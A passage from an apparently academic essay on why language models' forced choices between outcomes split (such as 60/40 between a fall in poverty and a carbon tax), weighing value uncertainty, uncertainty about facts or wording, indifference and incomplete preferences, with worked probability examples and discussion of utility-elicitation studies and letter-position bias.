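If she could not tell the options apart beforehand, the two values of $P^0$ are equal and cancel, leaving the logit formula. Bradley and Terry's alarm clocks also produce this formula.

The same formula therefore has two derivations. In the random utility derivation, $\lambda$ is the noise scale and the utilities themselves vary. If they vary because tastes change, a person who picks $x$ six times in ten and $y$ four times chooses correctly every time, because she always takes what she likes best at that moment. In Matějka and McKay's derivation, her tastes never change, $\lambda$ is the unit cost of information, and her four choices of $y$ are mistakes. In both, a 60% share implies a utility gap of about $0.41\lambda$, which can be very large when the cost of information is high.

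Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that for given prior beliefs, a rationally inattentive chooser can reproduce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, not just logit, if the cost of information takes a suitable form. Thurstone's model is one of these. Mazeika and colleagues find that a Thurstonian curve fits a language model's choices well, but we cannot tell from this fit whether the choices vary because the utilities change or because the language model has incomplete knowledge of fixed ones.

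The two accounts make different predictions when the menu changes. Suppose someone is equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that she knows to be exactly as fast as the red one. The standard logit formula now gives each option a probability of one third, so she becomes less likely to take the train even though only the color is new. In Matějka and McKay's model, she ignores the duplicate and still takes the train half the time. They also show that adding an option can make an existing one more popular, as in the frog example. Forced choices between two outcomes can't reveal either effect.

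### How thinking should change the split

If a split is due to value uncertainty, more thinking should make it more lopsided. Suppose a chooser gets a noisy impression of how much better $x$ is than $y$, and that one impression leads her to pick $x$ 60% of the time. The true gap is then 0.253 times the standard deviation of the error. If she averages $n$ independent impressions, the error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the probability that she picks $x$ is

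$$P_n(x \succ y) = \Phi(0.253\sqrt{n}).$$

That comes to 69% for four impressions and 84% for sixteen. If the two options are exactly equal, the split stays at 50/50 however many impressions she takes, because the average is as likely to favour one as the other.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent, and in real deliberation they often aren't. Someone who thinks of four reasons to support a carbon tax may find that three of them are versions of the same hope about future generations. If the errors on any two impressions have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ impressions has $\rho + (1-\rho)/n$ times the variance of a single impression. This factor never falls below $\rho$, so the share levels off at $\Phi(0.253/\sqrt{\rho})$ as $n$ grows. The table shows how much the correlation changes the share.

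| Number of considerations | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ is better, errors independent | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| $x$ is better, correlation 0.1 | 60% | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| $x$ is better, correlation 0.5 | 60% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| $x$ and $y$ equal, errors independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A split that does not change is weak evidence against value uncertainty, because errors in a language model's written reasoning are likely to be correlated. Each sentence depends on the ones before it, so an opening that favours one outcome may bias everything that follows.

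A split that sharpens with more thought can also mislead. Suppose the options are equally good, but the chooser always overlooks the same drawback of $x$. Averaging doesn't remove this repeated error, so more thought pushes her steadily towards $x$. The split would also sharpen if she were unsure how a carbon tax works and gradually reasoned it out, so we can't tell from sharpening alone whether her doubts were about value or fact.

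Choices between equal options stay at 50/50 only if the chooser had no initial bias. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' theory, a chooser who remains undecided however long she thinks falls back on that bias. A language model that is indifferent but initially leans 60/40 towards a familiar phrase could therefore stay at 60/40 indefinitely, and so could a model with incomplete preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also note some psychological evidence that people with too much time get distracted or tired and choose worse.

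It also matters who decides when to stop thinking. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) study a chooser who makes that decision herself. She is unsure of the utility of each option, and each moment she spends gathering information lowers her payoff by a constant amount. They find that her quick choices are more likely to be correct than her slow ones, as long as her prior beliefs are accurate. Clear evidence lets her stop early. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably close, so finding out which is better is no longer worth the time.

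For language models that choose how much to write before answering, this could make long reasoning coincide with even splits, even if thinking helps on every question. A fair test would set the amount of reasoning for the model and compare the same pair at different lengths. Studies of human response times face a similar difficulty. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) reports the common finding that people take longer when they are close to indifferent, but warns that response time alone may be an unreliable measure of how hard a problem is.

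### What people say about their own uncertainty

People can often report that they are unsure of their own choices. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, ran online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one, participants stated how much a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were, as a percentage, that its true worth to them lay within a one-dollar window around that amount. They expressed at least some doubt in more than 80% of these decisions. Participants who were doubtful about one decision tended to be doubtful about others (correlation of about 0.7).

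Participants who were less certain also varied more in their answers when they faced the same problem again, as expected under the value uncertainty reading. When Enke and Graeber made the lotteries harder to work out, for instance by giving the probabilities as algebraic expressions, participants reported more doubt and their answers responded less to the true probabilities. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral attenuation*, found the same pattern much more widely. In 93% of their experiments, the more uncertain people were about their best decision, the less their decisions changed when the relevant facts changed.

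These results show that uncertainty about the best choice is common and has measurable effects, but they don't show how much of it is uncertainty about what one values. Enke and Graeber say that their question captures several difficulties at once, including poor perception, trouble with calculation, faulty memory and uncertainty about one's preferences. Someone who is unsure what a lottery is worth may know how she feels about money but be bad at multiplying.

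Stated confidence can also differ from the split. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove that any two of these can improve while the third gets worse: how random a person's choices are, how confident she is that she picked the better option, and how well she chooses on average. One of their examples can be adapted to the choice between the fall in poverty and the carbon tax. Suppose a chooser is 98% sure of a moral view on which the fall in poverty is worth 1 and the tax 0. She gives the remaining 2% to a view on which the fall in poverty is also worth 1 but the tax is worth 100, because future generations count for so much. If the two views share a scale, the tax has an expected utility of 2 and the fall in poverty an expected utility of 1. She therefore picks the tax every time, a 100/0 split, even though she is 98% sure that the fall in poverty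 is better.

So value uncertainty doesn't produce a split by itself. The chooser in this example is very unsure but makes the same choice every time. She would split 60/40 only if her evidence, or the weight she gives it, varied from one occasion to the next.

Chambers and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these problems by asking how much compensation a person would need to switch to the other option. They prove that this amount, if measured in units of utility, tracks how well the person understands the choice. Measuring it in utility is difficult, especially for a language model, because a researcher would first need a good whose value to the model was already known.

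### Whether a language model can be unsure what it prefers

Preference discovery assumes that there is a real preference to discover. This is easy to accept for the woman with two job offers, because she will have to live with the job and may come to regret it. A language model doesn't have to live with the carbon tax, so it is less obvious what its real ranking could be, beyond the answers it gives when asked.

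One reply is that the ranking need only be a stable pattern that becomes clearer when the model has more to go on. Mazeika and colleagues predicted choices from a network's activity on single outcomes, and GPT-5.4 made more orderly choices in *Incoherent Values?* when it reasoned first. Both findings suggest such a pattern. If longer reasoning led a model to the same answer from many starting points and wordings, it would be natural to say it had been unsure and then worked out what it preferred, whatever one thinks about its inner life.

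The opposing view is that the reasoning creates the ranking. A sample that happens to begin with child mortality may build a case for the fall in poverty, while one that begins with sea levels may build a case for the tax. Both would end in a confident choice without having discovered anything. The blend of several rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to model choices would produce much the same pattern. More reasoning would make each sample more decisive without bringing the samples into agreement. If the final letter is certain in nearly every sample but the samples still split 60/40 however long the reasoning, there is little reason to say that the reasoning is uncovering a single ranking.

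In Cerreia-Vioglio's and Natenzon's theories, the chooser's answers split because she gets new evidence each time. A language model that answers with a single letter, without any reasoning, gets no new evidence. If its 60/40 split is value uncertainty, the 60% must itself be the network's degree of confidence that the fall in poverty is better. This is possible, since training rewards a network for giving each continuation about the probability with which it occurs, and the network might treat questions about value the same way. But a chooser that always took the outcome it thought more likely to be better would always answer "A", so the network would also have to pick its answer at random, with probabilities that match its confidence.

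These two forms of value uncertainty lead to different results when the model thinks longer. Suppose a researcher finds a hundred pairs for which a model's scores give 60/40 when it answers with a letter alone, and then has it reason about each pair at length. If the 60% is well-calibrated confidence, its answer after reasoning should go against the initial favourite in about forty of the pairs. If the split comes from random error around a fixed utility, the initial favourite should win nearly all of them, because on that account the better option already has the majority however long the model thinks. If the preference is weak and the noise has nothing to do with ignorance, most pairs should stay close to 60/40.

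A researcher can score a model's confidence on factual questions against the truth. Questions of value have no agreed answer key, so the researcher would instead be checking the model's quick answers against its own slower ones. This test can show that the quick answers predict the slower ones, but it would not detect a bias that affects both.

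## The split as uncertainty about facts or wording

The woman with two job offers knows all the facts but is unsure what she values. A chooser can also have settled values but be unsure what an option would lead to or what its description means. This uncertainty can make two options look almost equally good, even though the chooser would strongly prefer one of them if she knew the truth.

### A near tie between two strong preferences

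Suppose a chooser wants to save as many lives as possible. Option A funds a new health programme that saves 10 people if it works and nobody if it fails. Option B saves 4 people for certain. She thinks the programme has a 41% chance of working, so the expected number of lives saved is 0.41 × 10 = 4.1 for A and 4 for B.

Let her utility be the number of lives saved, and suppose she chooses by the logit formula with a noise scale of 1. She then picks A with probability

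$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4.1 - 4)}} \approx 0.52.$$

Her 52/48 split over many repetitions looks like near indifference, but she has a strong preference once we tell her whether the programme works. If it works, A saves 6 more people than B, and she picks A 99.8% of the time. If it fails, A saves 4 fewer, and she picks A 2% of the time. When she doesn't know, these opposite preferences almost cancel after she weights them by her beliefs.

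She would also gain a lot from learning whether the programme works. If she has to choose now, the better option saves 4.1 people on average. If she knew first, she would take A if the programme works and B if it doesn't, and save 0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 4 = 6.46 people on average. Knowing would let her save 2.36 more people on average, although the two options differ by only 0.1. Someone whose options were almost equally good whatever the facts would gain almost nothing from learning them.

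The choice between the fall in poverty and the carbon tax could have this structure. The tax might cut emissions sharply, or factories might move abroad and leave emissions almost unchanged. A model might strongly favor the tax in the first case and the fall in poverty in the second, and still split 60/40 because it is uncertain which case holds.

### Doubt alone does not make a chooser waver

Being unsure whether the programme works does not make a chooser split between A and B if she consistently maximises expected utility. With a belief of 41%, she compares 4.1 with 4 and picks A every time, just as the patient with two possible cures always takes the more promising treatment. With a belief of 39%, she would pick B every time.

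The 52/48 split therefore depends on both her doubt and the logit noise. Her doubt brings the two expected utilities close together, and the noise then makes her choice between them nearly random. If she thought the programme had a 90% chance of working, the expected utilities would be 9 and 4, and she would pick A 99% of the time with the same noise.

The evenness of the split is also a poor measure of how unsure she is. She is most unsure about the programme when her belief is 50%, but she then picks A 73% of the time. Her split is exactly even when her belief is 40%, because the expected utilities are equal there.

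Her choices can also split because her belief varies between samples, even if she always picks the best option given that belief. Suppose she weighs the evidence afresh each time, and her estimates average 41% with a standard deviation of four percentage points. She picks A whenever her estimate is above 40%, which happens about 60% of the time. A language model that reasons before answering could behave like this, since each sample may bring up different evidence about similar programmes.

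A sample may also settle the fact before it compares the options. It might begin by noting that new programmes often fail, conclude that this one will, and then choose as if failure were certain. If 41% of the samples conclude that the programme works and 59% that it fails, the overall share of A is

$$0.41 \times 0.998 + 0.59 \times 0.018 \approx 0.42.$$

The split is now 42/58. Most samples pick B, although A has the higher expected utility by the chooser's own beliefs and values.

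The two procedures differ in when they average over the possible facts. Let $L(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ be the probability of picking A when its utility is $g$ higher than B's, and let $p$ be the chance that the programme works. A chooser who averages the utility differences first picks A with probability $L(6p - 4(1-p))$. A chooser who first settles whether the programme works picks A with probability $p\,L(6) + (1-p)\,L(-4)$. The table gives the share of A choices for both.

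| Chance that the programme works | Averages first | Settles the fact first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 21% |
| 41% | 52% | 42% |
| 60% | 88% | 61% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

When each sample settles the fact first, the split stays close to the model's degree of belief and depends very little on how many lives are at stake. A researcher who states the odds in the prompt can look for this pattern by changing them. At 41%, the two procedures give splits only ten points apart, which takes a few hundred answers to detect reliably, but at 60% the splits are far apart.

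A model that answers with a single letter can't reach different conclusions in different samples, but it could still produce the right-hand column if it gave "A" roughly the probability that the programme works.

### What the question invites the model to infer

Surveys of models' values rarely include odds. Mazeika and colleagues tell the model that the options "describe observations about the state of the world" and then ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" An observation is evidence of other things, so this wording may lead the model to infer what else is likely to be true.

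One of their outcomes is "The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation." A reader learns that the US central bank has raised rates and that inflation was high enough to worry it. A model that rejects this outcome may dislike high interest rates, or only the inflation. If the sentence ended after "2%", the model would have to guess the reason for the rise.

We can write this as a formula. Let $s$ be a full description of how the world might be. The expected utility of an outcome text $x$ is

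$$U(x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,U(s),$$

where $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $s$ once it has read $x$. Each one-line outcome is therefore an implicit lottery, and its utility depends on the model's beliefs as well as its values. Two models with identical values could split differently over the carbon tax because one expects it to cut emissions more. Even a model's exchange rate between lives in two countries could partly reflect what it infers about the people saved, such as their age.

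The same sum covers doubts about wording. If interest rates are 4%, a rise "by 2%" could take them to 6% or to 4.08%. "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" is similarly ambiguous. If 10% of the world is poor, a relative decline of 10% leaves 9% poor, and a decline of ten percentage points leaves none. Other outcomes on the list begin with "You", as in "You receive a kayak." It is unclear whether "You" means the language model, which can't use a kayak, or a person it is supposed to imagine.

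Mazeika and colleagues' wording of the question is defensible because real events come with causes and consequences, which a model acting in the world will have to take into account. Asking the model to hold everything else equal would come closer to isolating its attitude to the event itself, but that can be hard to imagine, since central banks usually raise rates in response to inflation. Researchers need to interpret the answers according to which question they asked. Someone who wants to know whether a model objects to high interest rates will learn little from a question that also involves inflation.

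### Testing whether utilities follow the odds

If an outcome's utility depends on the model's beliefs as the formula describes, it should change with the probabilities of the possible results. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in three ways, starting with explicit lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0." They compared lotteries with other outcomes in forced choices and fitted a utility to each lottery. If a model maximises expected utility, the utility of this lottery should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and $0. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller in more capable models.

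This is evidence that stated odds affect the larger models' utilities in roughly the right proportion. The evidence is weaker when the prizes have similar utilities, because any model that ranks a lottery between its two prizes must then give it a utility close to the expected utility. If the prizes have utilities of 0 and 0.4 and the odds are even, the error can't exceed 0.2.

The test also can't show whether a model averages over the results or settles on one of them in each sample. Suppose the model treats the lottery as $100 in half the samples and as $0 in the other half. It would then pick the lottery half the time over any outcome between the two prizes. A Thurstonian fit would give the lottery a mean about halfway between the prizes and a large $\sigma$. If the model averaged over the results, the mean would be about the same but $\sigma$ would be smaller. Mazeika and colleagues compared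 the utilities of lotteries with the average utilities of their prizes, so we would need the estimates of $\sigma$ to tell the two cases apart.

A model may also know the odds and the payouts without having combined them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More Than Just Style*, a study of personality in small language models. They trained one variant of each model to favour logic and another to favour personal values. They gave the models choices between risky options, with and without the expected payoffs worked out. These extra figures follow from the probabilities and payouts already in the prompt, so they should make no difference to a consistent maximiser. Yet they changed 82.5% of the choices of the logic variant of Llama 3.1 8B, and 50% of the choices of the values variant. The reported differences imply that the original model, before either kind of training, changed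 its choice every time. The program always took the most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

These models are small, and the test used only 80 prompts. Differences between the variants were statistically significant in only two of the four models, and larger models may well do the arithmetic without help. A model might also take the added figures as a hint that it should maximise expected payoff. Still, the result is a reason to treat poor calculation as a separate source of uncertainty. Enke and Graeber's participants had the same difficulty when they saw probabilities written as algebra.

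The second test by Mazeika and colleagues is closer to the choice between poverty and the carbon tax, because the model has to supply the odds. They found that the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the individual candidates. The error again shrank as models became more capable, and its correlation with MMLU score was about −0.68. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models take the underlying events into account, since there are no stated odds to plug into a formula.

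If so, a near tie between a Democratic victory and some other outcome could hide strong preferences among the candidates, just as a near tie between A and B hides strong preferences about the programme. But a match with the average is convincing only if the probabilities come from somewhere other than the choices. Suppose three candidates have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the utility of a Democratic victory is 1.2. Probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% give this average, but so do 30%, 60% and 10%. Any utility between those of the best and worst candidates matches the average for some set of probabilities. One remedy is to ask the model for its probabilities separately, which some researchers do to recover the costs behind a model's choices.

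The third test concerns causes and effects. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. A scenario might give a 70% chance of the good end from one start and a 20% chance from the other. They then looked for two rewards, one for each end state, that would reproduce the model's utilities for all four states. If the model values a starting state only for where it leads, the utility of that state should be

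$$V(s) = p_s R_{\text{good}} + (1 - p_s) R_{\text{bad}},$$

where $p_s$ is the chance of reaching the good end from $s$. With chances of 70% and 20%, the two starting states should differ by half as much as the two ends do. The fit was better in larger models. It became much worse when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

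So the utilities fit real-world causes better than they fit an invented alternative. But a model could pass this test without reasoning about causes. If it assigned high utility to both hard work and promotions because people speak well of both, its utilities would also fit the realistic probabilities better than the reversed ones. A stricter test would specify in the prompt that this firm promotes people purely by length of service, then check whether the utility of hard work falls.

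### Translations and rewordings

The phrase "implied state of the world" probably does little to determine the overall ranking, at least in the two models that Mazeika and colleagues checked. They found that utilities correlated strongly across translations and rewordings. The rewordings included simpler questions such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?", which mention neither observations nor implied states. Utilities drawn at random did not correlate this strongly.

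The check does not show that the models ignore what the outcomes imply, because every version contains the same outcomes. A rise in interest rates "to combat inflation" implies inflation in French as much as in English. A fall "by 10%" is also ambiguous in many languages. A model that always reads it as a tenth of the present rate will give stable answers in all of them despite the ambiguity. Researchers would learn more about wording uncertainty from versions that state different meanings explicitly, such as "by a tenth of the present rate" and "by ten percentage points".

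Single splits can also change a lot even when the correlation is high. Suppose the utilities of the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and a rewording shifts each of them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The utilities before and after the rewording still correlate at 0.98, but the gap between any two outcomes typically moves by about 0.28 in either direction. If the combined noise has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of that size turns a 60/40 split into 49/51 or 70/30.

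### Gaps that models fill in silently

Models often fill in missing information with their own assumptions. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model with 120 billion parameters. They gave each model lists of people's preferences and asked questions, only some of which could be answered from the lists. The models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, and in several settings they almost never recognised that information was missing.

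One set of questions asked about bundles of items. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to a date. We can't tell whether she would rather have the apple and the date or the banana and the cherry, since the first bundle contains both the best item and the worst. In cases like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained twenty. Few responses mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

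The experiment used the preferences of imaginary people, so it doesn't measure the models' own values, but it suggests that missing information doesn't always produce a split. If the model makes the same unstated assumption in every sample, it will choose the same option nearly every time and appear to have a strong preference. Its choices would shift sharply if the prompt stated a different assumption. A researcher who looks for factual and wording uncertainty only in near ties would miss these cases.

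The available answers also affect how models respond. When Hosseini and colleagues let the models choose "there is not enough information to decide" from a list, the models recognised more of the unanswerable questions. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet also picked that answer for some questions it could have answered. A forced choice between "A" and "B" excludes this answer, so the model has to fill in the missing information or fall back on some other rule.

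Missing information matters only if it would change the choice. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this idea in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. In one kind of task, an assistant has to act on someone's preferences without knowing which of two neighbouring items that person ranks higher. If the same action is best under both possible rankings, the assistant should take it. Otherwise, it should ask. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in about 93% of the benchmark's 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 came in tasks where it could have acted straight away.

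This is the opposite of the failure Hosseini and colleagues found. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues explicitly gave the models the option of asking. Spelling out the required form of the answer also changed the decisions. In a version of the benchmark made of matched pairs, Astra got both decisions right in 77% of pairs with the original instructions and in 98% with the more explicit ones. How a model handles missing information therefore depends partly on the format, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting a one-letter reply.

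### Clarifying the question in several ways

The most direct way to find out how much of a split comes from doubts about facts or wording is to settle those doubts in different ways and compare the answers. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu et al., 2023) turned this into a general method. In one of its examples, a model is asked "Who is the president of this country?" and may be unsure because the question doesn't name a country or because the model doesn't know who holds the office. The method separates these sources by adding a clarification, such as a sentence stating that the country is the United States, and repeating this with other countries.

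To separate sources of uncertainty, researchers often train several copies of a network and see where they disagree. This takes a great deal of compute for large language models. Hou and colleagues instead keep the network fixed and vary the question. They had first tried a version of the older approach that needed less compute, showing ChatGPT a different set of worked examples each time, but it barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones.

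Their method measures uncertainty by entropy. For a choice split with shares $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 1 bit for a 50/50 split, 0.97 for 60/40 and 0 for 100/0. Let $X$ be the question, $C$ a clarification and $Y$ the answer. The total uncertainty then divides into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big].$$

The last term is the average entropy that remains once the question is clear. The mutual information $I(Y; C \mid X)$ measures how much the answers differ between clarifications.

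Suppose a researcher specifies the fall in poverty as either a tenth of the present rate or ten percentage points, and the model assigns the two readings equal probability. The table shows three ways the pooled answers could split 60/40. The first two columns give the share of answers that choose the fall in poverty over the carbon tax under each reading.

| A tenth of the rate | Ten percentage points | Pooled share | Uncertainty from wording | Uncertainty that remains |
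|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.97 |
| 45% | 75% | 60% | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 100% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.36 |

In the top row, the ambiguity does not contribute to the split. In the bottom row, it accounts for most of the uncertainty, and the model has a clear preference under each reading. The method works equally well for facts. If we add to the programme example that the programme works, or that it fails, and weight the answers by 41% and 59%, the total uncertainty is 0.98 bits, of which about 0.89 comes from the missing fact.

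Twenty answers per clarification are too few to detect small differences. If two readings have the same true share of 60%, their measured shares will still differ by about twelve points on average, so the middle row would be hard to tell from the top one.

The calculation applies to the pooled answers, which may not match the split the model gives when nobody clarifies the question. In the programme example, the pooled answers always come to 42/58. Without clarification, a chooser who averages over the possible facts gives 52/48, and a chooser who settles the fact in each sample gives 42/58. Comparing the pooled and unclarified splits is therefore another way to tell these choosers apart.

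Hou and colleagues treat the uncertainty that remains once a question is clarified as an estimate of what the model doesn't know. They note that this departs from the usual definition and assumes that ambiguity in the question is the only source of uncertainty that better knowledge could not remove. That assumption is unlikely to hold for questions about preferences. Even when every fact and word is clear, the model may have a weak preference, be unsure what it values, be indifferent or have no ranking of the options.

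The results also depend on where the clarifications come from. In the tasks built by Li and colleagues, the possible rankings follow from the problem, so a program can list them all, but nobody can list everything that "a national carbon tax" might mean. If the model writes the clarifications, it may leave out readings that it assumes without considering them. If a researcher writes them, the researcher has to guess how likely the model finds each one. A clarification that the tax is 200 dollars a tonne settles the rate, but it may also make the model consider heating bills for the first time. If the split then changes, the cause could be that new consideration rather than the rate.

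## The split as indifference or the lack of a ranking

A model's choices between the fall in poverty and the carbon tax may still split after a researcher has stated every relevant fact, defined every word and let the model think for as long as it needs. The model may then have nothing left to find out. It may value the two outcomes exactly equally, or it may have no ranking of them. In either case, something other than the value it places on the outcomes determines which letter it picks.

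### Equal, unranked or undecided

Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are complete, which means that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference here means valuing the options exactly equally, so someone who is indifferent between two ten-pound notes will take whichever one comes with a free pen.

Preferences are incomplete when none of the three relations holds between two options. A student may prefer neither a year in Rome nor a year of cello lessons to the other, yet deny that they are equally good, because nothing he cares about settles how to weigh them. Unlike the woman with two job offers, who has a ranking she hasn't yet worked out and can discover by thinking more, the student has no ranking to discover, although more thought may lead him to form one.

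No utility function can represent incomplete preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A Thurstonian fit still gives each outcome a mean, so it cannot leave a pair unranked. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a chooser may have "preferential gaps", and they use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. But this proxy counts an indifferent model as less complete, even though indifference is compatible with completeness. For example, a model that was indifferent among all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and split 50/50 on every pair.

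### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test that seems to separate a tie from a missing ranking, which is to improve one option slightly and check whether it becomes better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* says that Leonard Savage hinted at this test in 1954 and that Joseph Raz later gave a well-known example. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

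Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Call the legal career $A$, the same career with an extra \$1,000 $A^+$, and the musical career $B$. The argument has three premises:

1. The chooser prefers neither $A$ nor $B$ to the other.
2. She prefers $A^+$ to $A$.
3. She does not prefer $A^+$ to $B$.

Suppose she were indifferent between $A$ and $B$. Since she prefers $A^+$ to $A$, and $B$ is exactly as good as $A$, she would have to prefer $A^+$ to $B$. This contradicts the third premise, so she isn't indifferent. The first premise rules out a preference either way, so her preferences are incomplete.

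Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes a case in which he has no preference between $A$ and $B$, and still has none when somebody slightly improves either one. Testing improvements to both options is useful for language models, because a researcher can never establish from a finite sample that a split is exactly even. If the model slightly prefers the carbon tax, a small improvement to the fall in poverty might only make up the difference, and the researcher could mistake the resulting even split for the lack of a ranking. Improving the tax as well guards against this mistake, because it would widen the tax's lead.

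The argument also relies on transitivity, the principle that whatever is better than one of two equal options is better than the other. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that someone who is sure that preferences are complete can accept the same three premises, conclude that the chooser is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, and give up transitivity instead. The test alone doesn't favor either conclusion.

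A chooser can easily violate transitivity. Suppose she notices a difference of one dollar between two salaries, but compares whole careers only roughly and treats them as tied unless one is much better. If $A^+$ is career $A$ with one more dollar of salary, she prefers $A^+$ to $A$ but treats both as tied with a different career $B$, even if each career has a definite value for her. Raleigh cites a study by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people would violate transitivity in such cases. Researchers can't assume that language models satisfy it either, given the cycle that Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B.

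Some philosophers accept that an option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, yet think the two can still be compared. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that any two things of value can be compared, and that there are more ways to compare them than people suppose. Her later work calls one of these ways being "on a par". She holds that Mozart and Michelangelo are neither equally creative nor ranked, but are comparable because Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and a series of small steps leads from the bad sculptor up to Michelangelo. John Broome and others think instead that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it can be indeterminate which of two careers is better. Forced choices can't settle this dispute, because parity and vagueness could both produce a split that survives a small improvement to one option.

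### What an unsure chooser would do

The person choosing between law and music may not know which career is better for her. Raleigh attributes this view to Donald Regan, who argued that a rational person in her position should judge only that she is uncertain. An extra \$1,000 won't remove that uncertainty.

Gustafsson and Espinoza (2010), in *Conflicting reasons in the small-improvement argument*, make a related objection. They accept that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but argue that these reasons conflict and so don't support believing all the premises together. Uncertainty could produce such a conflict. If her opinion doesn't change when the legal salary rises, that suggests she had only a rough idea of how the careers compare, which would give her little ground for the first premise, that she prefers neither. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that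 changing one of the premises removes the conflict.

The uncertainty objection explains what a chooser says better than it explains what she picks. Suppose she thinks law and music are equally likely to be the better career for her, and by the same margin. The two careers then have equal expected utility, so if she maximises expected utility, she takes the legal career with the extra \$1,000 every time, even though she would still say that she doesn't know which career is better.

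If someone is indifferent between two options and one is slightly improved, her choices can stay split only if her assessment varies from one occasion to the next. In Natenzon's theory, similar options are easier to compare, so a small improvement may be easy to detect and still barely change the choice against a different option. Suppose a model holds a fall in poverty and a carbon tax to be exactly equally good. A researcher raises the fall in poverty from 10% to 10.1%, and the model picks the larger fall over the smaller one 95% of the time. If its errors about the two falls have a correlation of 0.99 and its errors about the tax are independent of them, it picks the larger fall over the tax only 57% of the time. Because its choices stay nearly split after the improvement, the model can appear to have no ranking of the original options even though it holds them exactly equal.

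The test is most informative when a small improvement breaks the tie. If the model chooses the 10.1% version over the tax nearly every time, and an equally small improvement to the tax reverses the result, the two original outcomes were very close in expected utility for the model. This is evidence against a missing ranking. The model may still be unsure which outcome is better, like the chooser who takes the improved legal career every time. If the split barely moves, that rules out indifference only for a chooser who makes no errors. Value uncertainty, incomplete preferences, rough comparison and noise all remain possible. A value ladder, which tests progressively larger improvements, gives more information.

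A puzzle about closed boxes offers another way to look for incomplete preferences. A coin toss decides which of two boxes holds prize $A$ and which holds prize $B$. The chooser doesn't see the result, and somebody then adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes offer an even chance of each prize, but the left one also has the dollar. A chooser who maximises expected utility should therefore take the left box, whether she is indifferent between the prizes or unsure which is better.

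Someone with no ranking of the prizes can reason differently. She is choosing between $A$ with a dollar and $B$ if the coin landed heads, and between $B$ with a dollar and $A$ if it landed tails. She knows that she has no preference in either case, and philosophers disagree about whether she must still take the dollar. If a model often left the dollar here but reliably took one in simpler choices, that would be some evidence of incomplete preferences, though the model might just be confused by the coin.

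### Always answering "A"

A model with no preference between two outcomes still has to answer with a letter, and many models always give the same one. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often answered "A" whichever outcome it labelled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B" in such cases. When the paper appeared, some readers objected that an outcome's position often mattered more than its content, so the survey was measuring weak preferences at best. Mazeika and colleagues responded in an appendix, arguing that always picking one letter is a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference when they can't say "neither".

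They give two pieces of evidence. First, averaging over both orders of the options, so that "always A" counted as 50/50, made fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across many models. Second, when GPT-4o chose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to \$10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to \$1,000, it took the car in both.

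The better fit shows that the letter carried little information about value on these pairs, which is a good reason to average over the two orders, but it doesn't show that the models were indifferent. Without averaging, a pair on which the model always answers "A" is counted as a unanimous preference for whichever outcome came first. Averaging removes these false preferences, which improves the predictions no matter why the model always answered "A". The answers would also average to 50/50 if the model was unsure which outcome was better and fell back on "A", or if it had no ranking. A program that printed "A" without reading the options would average 50/50 on every pair.

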